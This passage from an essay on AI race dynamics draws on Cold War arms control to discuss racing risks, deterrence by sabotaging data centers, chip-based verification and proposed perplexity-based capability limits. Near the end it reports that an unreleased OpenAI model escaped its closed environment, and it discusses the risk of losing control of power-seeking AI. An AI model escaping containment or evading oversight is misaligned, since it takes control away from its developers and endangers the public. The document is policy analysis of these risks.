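In one way this makes restraint easier, because Washington can pass a law that binds every American AI company, while no American law could have bound Stalin. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Fear of a foreign rival then becomes an argument against slowing the race at home.

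The risk also grows with the number of developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn of a *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a disastrous step to be safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 10 percent with two developers and 40 percent with ten.

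AI's commercial value makes restraint harder. Nixon gave up germ weapons that had no commercial market and little military use, while AI is already a major part of the economy. A state that can retaliate after any surprise attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The Cold War cases suggest that leaders mostly give up what they expect to gain little from. If so, they will find AI much harder to limit than missile defense. They might still accept a limit on only the most capable future systems, which would not affect products already on sale.

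### A danger to the winner

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to build superintelligence would expose the United States to three risks. It could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from the Cold War.

Nobody can count AI the way analysts count missiles, and that uncertainty could lead to war. Two governments might both think they were stronger, or one might fear that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States could already fight over. On the other hand, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and both countries would be reluctant to attack a nuclear power over what looked like harmless research.

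The third risk gives each side a selfish reason for caution that Truman never had. His scientists thought a Super might make the world more dangerous, but not that a working one would itself attack the country that built it. The third risk also gives each side a reason to help its rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviets about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A government that discovered how to keep AI under control would have an even better reason to share the method, since it would be in danger if its rival's AI escaped.

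All this depends on leaders believing in the danger. By 1946 everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but the risk of losing control of AI rests largely on theory and on incidents that have so far done limited harm. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043, so a leader who consulted experts would hear them disagree. A trusted AI adviser could perhaps do the most good here. Even then, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

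### The case for staying ahead

Some people who take the danger seriously still want the United States to lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country give up some of it to spend extra time on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. In some race models, rivals who are far apart have less reason to cut corners, which supports part of this argument.

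Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes a lot. China would have to let the Americans reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept their terms or lose a conflict without inflicting more harm than the Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, though the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A monopoly on superintelligence could even help a dictator take power in the United States.

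The history of MIRV supports their doubts about how a government would use a lead. Nixon had one and could have made a serious offer to trade it for a ban, but he didn't.

According to Hatz, *Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts: making the United States more competitive, keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and deterring any country from using superintelligence to seize dominance. The deterrent, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, is a version of the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other. A government that rushed to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centers.

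This strategy doesn't need anyone to win, and it allows for the possibility that a weak country would have little to bargain with. But a threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the attack would probably work and the attacker could detect the dash in advance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

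They also question whether China is racing at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear race, and they don't find Chinese officials talking publicly as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia ship some advanced chips to China. Much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry, which has a stake in whether the threat is believed, as the Air Force did when it estimated Soviet missile numbers. Still, a government's public statements are limited evidence of what it is doing in secret. A false belief that China is racing could also become true, because China may start racing if it thinks the Americans already are.

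### Speed and copying

Herbert York argued that Truman could safely have waited, since turning one successful test into a large stockpile took years. Developers with enough chips can run many copies of an AI model as soon as they finish training it. A government that held back might therefore have much less time to respond after learning that its rival had succeeded. Skeptics answer that even a brilliant AI's inventions would still have to go through procurement and factories. Those delays may slow new weapons, but they matter less for cyberattacks or AI research, which need few new factories.

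Toby Ord, in work that Hatz reviews, expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak to rivals about as fast as they did from the wartime bomb program. He concludes that researchers can't put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind to leave them time. This is another problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work.

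If leads don't last, though, a country gains less by racing and loses less by holding back. In the earlier games, easy copying would lower the payoff for racing alone from 5 and raise the payoff for holding back while the rival races from 0. Both changes favor restraint, but the effect would be weaker if a lead of even a few months could be decisive.

A stolen or published model would be very hard to contain. A trained model is a long list of numbers called *weights*, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A country with a bomb's design still needs uranium or plutonium, but someone with a finished model's weights already has most of what they need to use it. Publishing the weights is irreversible in a stricter sense than Truman's order of January 1950, which he could still have canceled.

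### Finding out what a rival has built

Bundy's test ban needed no inspectors because other countries could detect a test from outside, but they can't detect the training of a model that way. Researchers have therefore looked for something physical to monitor, and most have settled on chips. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see a useful similarity between advanced chips and uranium, since only a few companies can make the chips. But chips are harder to find because they aren't radioactive. Baker, whose work is also in the review, thinks governments could make checking AI about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

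Better training methods could undermine this approach, because they let developers do more with the same chips. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some were the most capable models in the world when they came out, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. A treaty that limited only training runs above that size would not have covered them.

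Unlike bomb makers, AI companies sell their products, so rivals can learn something by testing them. But rivals can only test what a company has chosen to release. Anthropic's own figures, described in the same article, include three models from August, September and November 2026 that the public had not seen, and the last was much more capable than anything the company was selling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

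### A proposed limit on capability

By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves warning of the danger and asking for limits. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure those limits.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

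Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but didn't know what they would be. He wanted developers to promise not to cross an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. He admitted that publishing the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Inspections posed a similar but larger problem for the Soviets in 1946.

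On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how capable it could become relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

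Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss (about 0.904) but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Kaplan warned that capping only the first stage would lead companies to put more effort into the second, which might be more dangerous. Gerard Smith had made much the same objection to partial arms limits.

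Companies also calculate the score differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 91. The score is 0.91 if the passage is divided into 100 tokens but 0.70 if it is divided into 130, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. A company that wanted to hide its progress could use longer tokens to raise its score.

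Each company also tests its models on its own private code. An outside body could solve these problems by scoring every model on the same secret text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. The scores still wouldn't measure what the models learned in the second stage, and companies would have to give the outside body access to unreleased models. Kaplan's reply does suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

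### Restraint without an agreement

AI companies have sometimes held back on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. Altman and Brockman later wrote that a pause in September came at "a real competitive cost." On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

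These pauses are some evidence for Shulman's view that people who see the danger will slow down. But they are short, and neither company has given up trying to build more capable AI. In the same essay where they asked for limits, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, as a player in an assurance game would.

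A company that only wanted its rivals to slow down might also call for common limits. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's proposal, cites critics who suspect that the company wants such limits to buy time. The Soviets had similar suspicions about Baruch. An outside check on compliance could make the motive matter less, because a company that kept to the limits would be holding back whatever its reasons.

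American companies are also constrained by antitrust law, which would not have applied to a treaty between Truman and Stalin, although Truman would have needed the Senate's consent. Antitrust law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to produce less can be illegal. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each company could adopt individually, which should be easier to defend in court. But separate promises give each company less assurance that the others will keep theirs.

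The government could remove this obstacle by setting the limits itself or by allowing companies to agree on them. Neither would bind companies in China, so a limit on both countries would still require a treaty and a way to check compliance.
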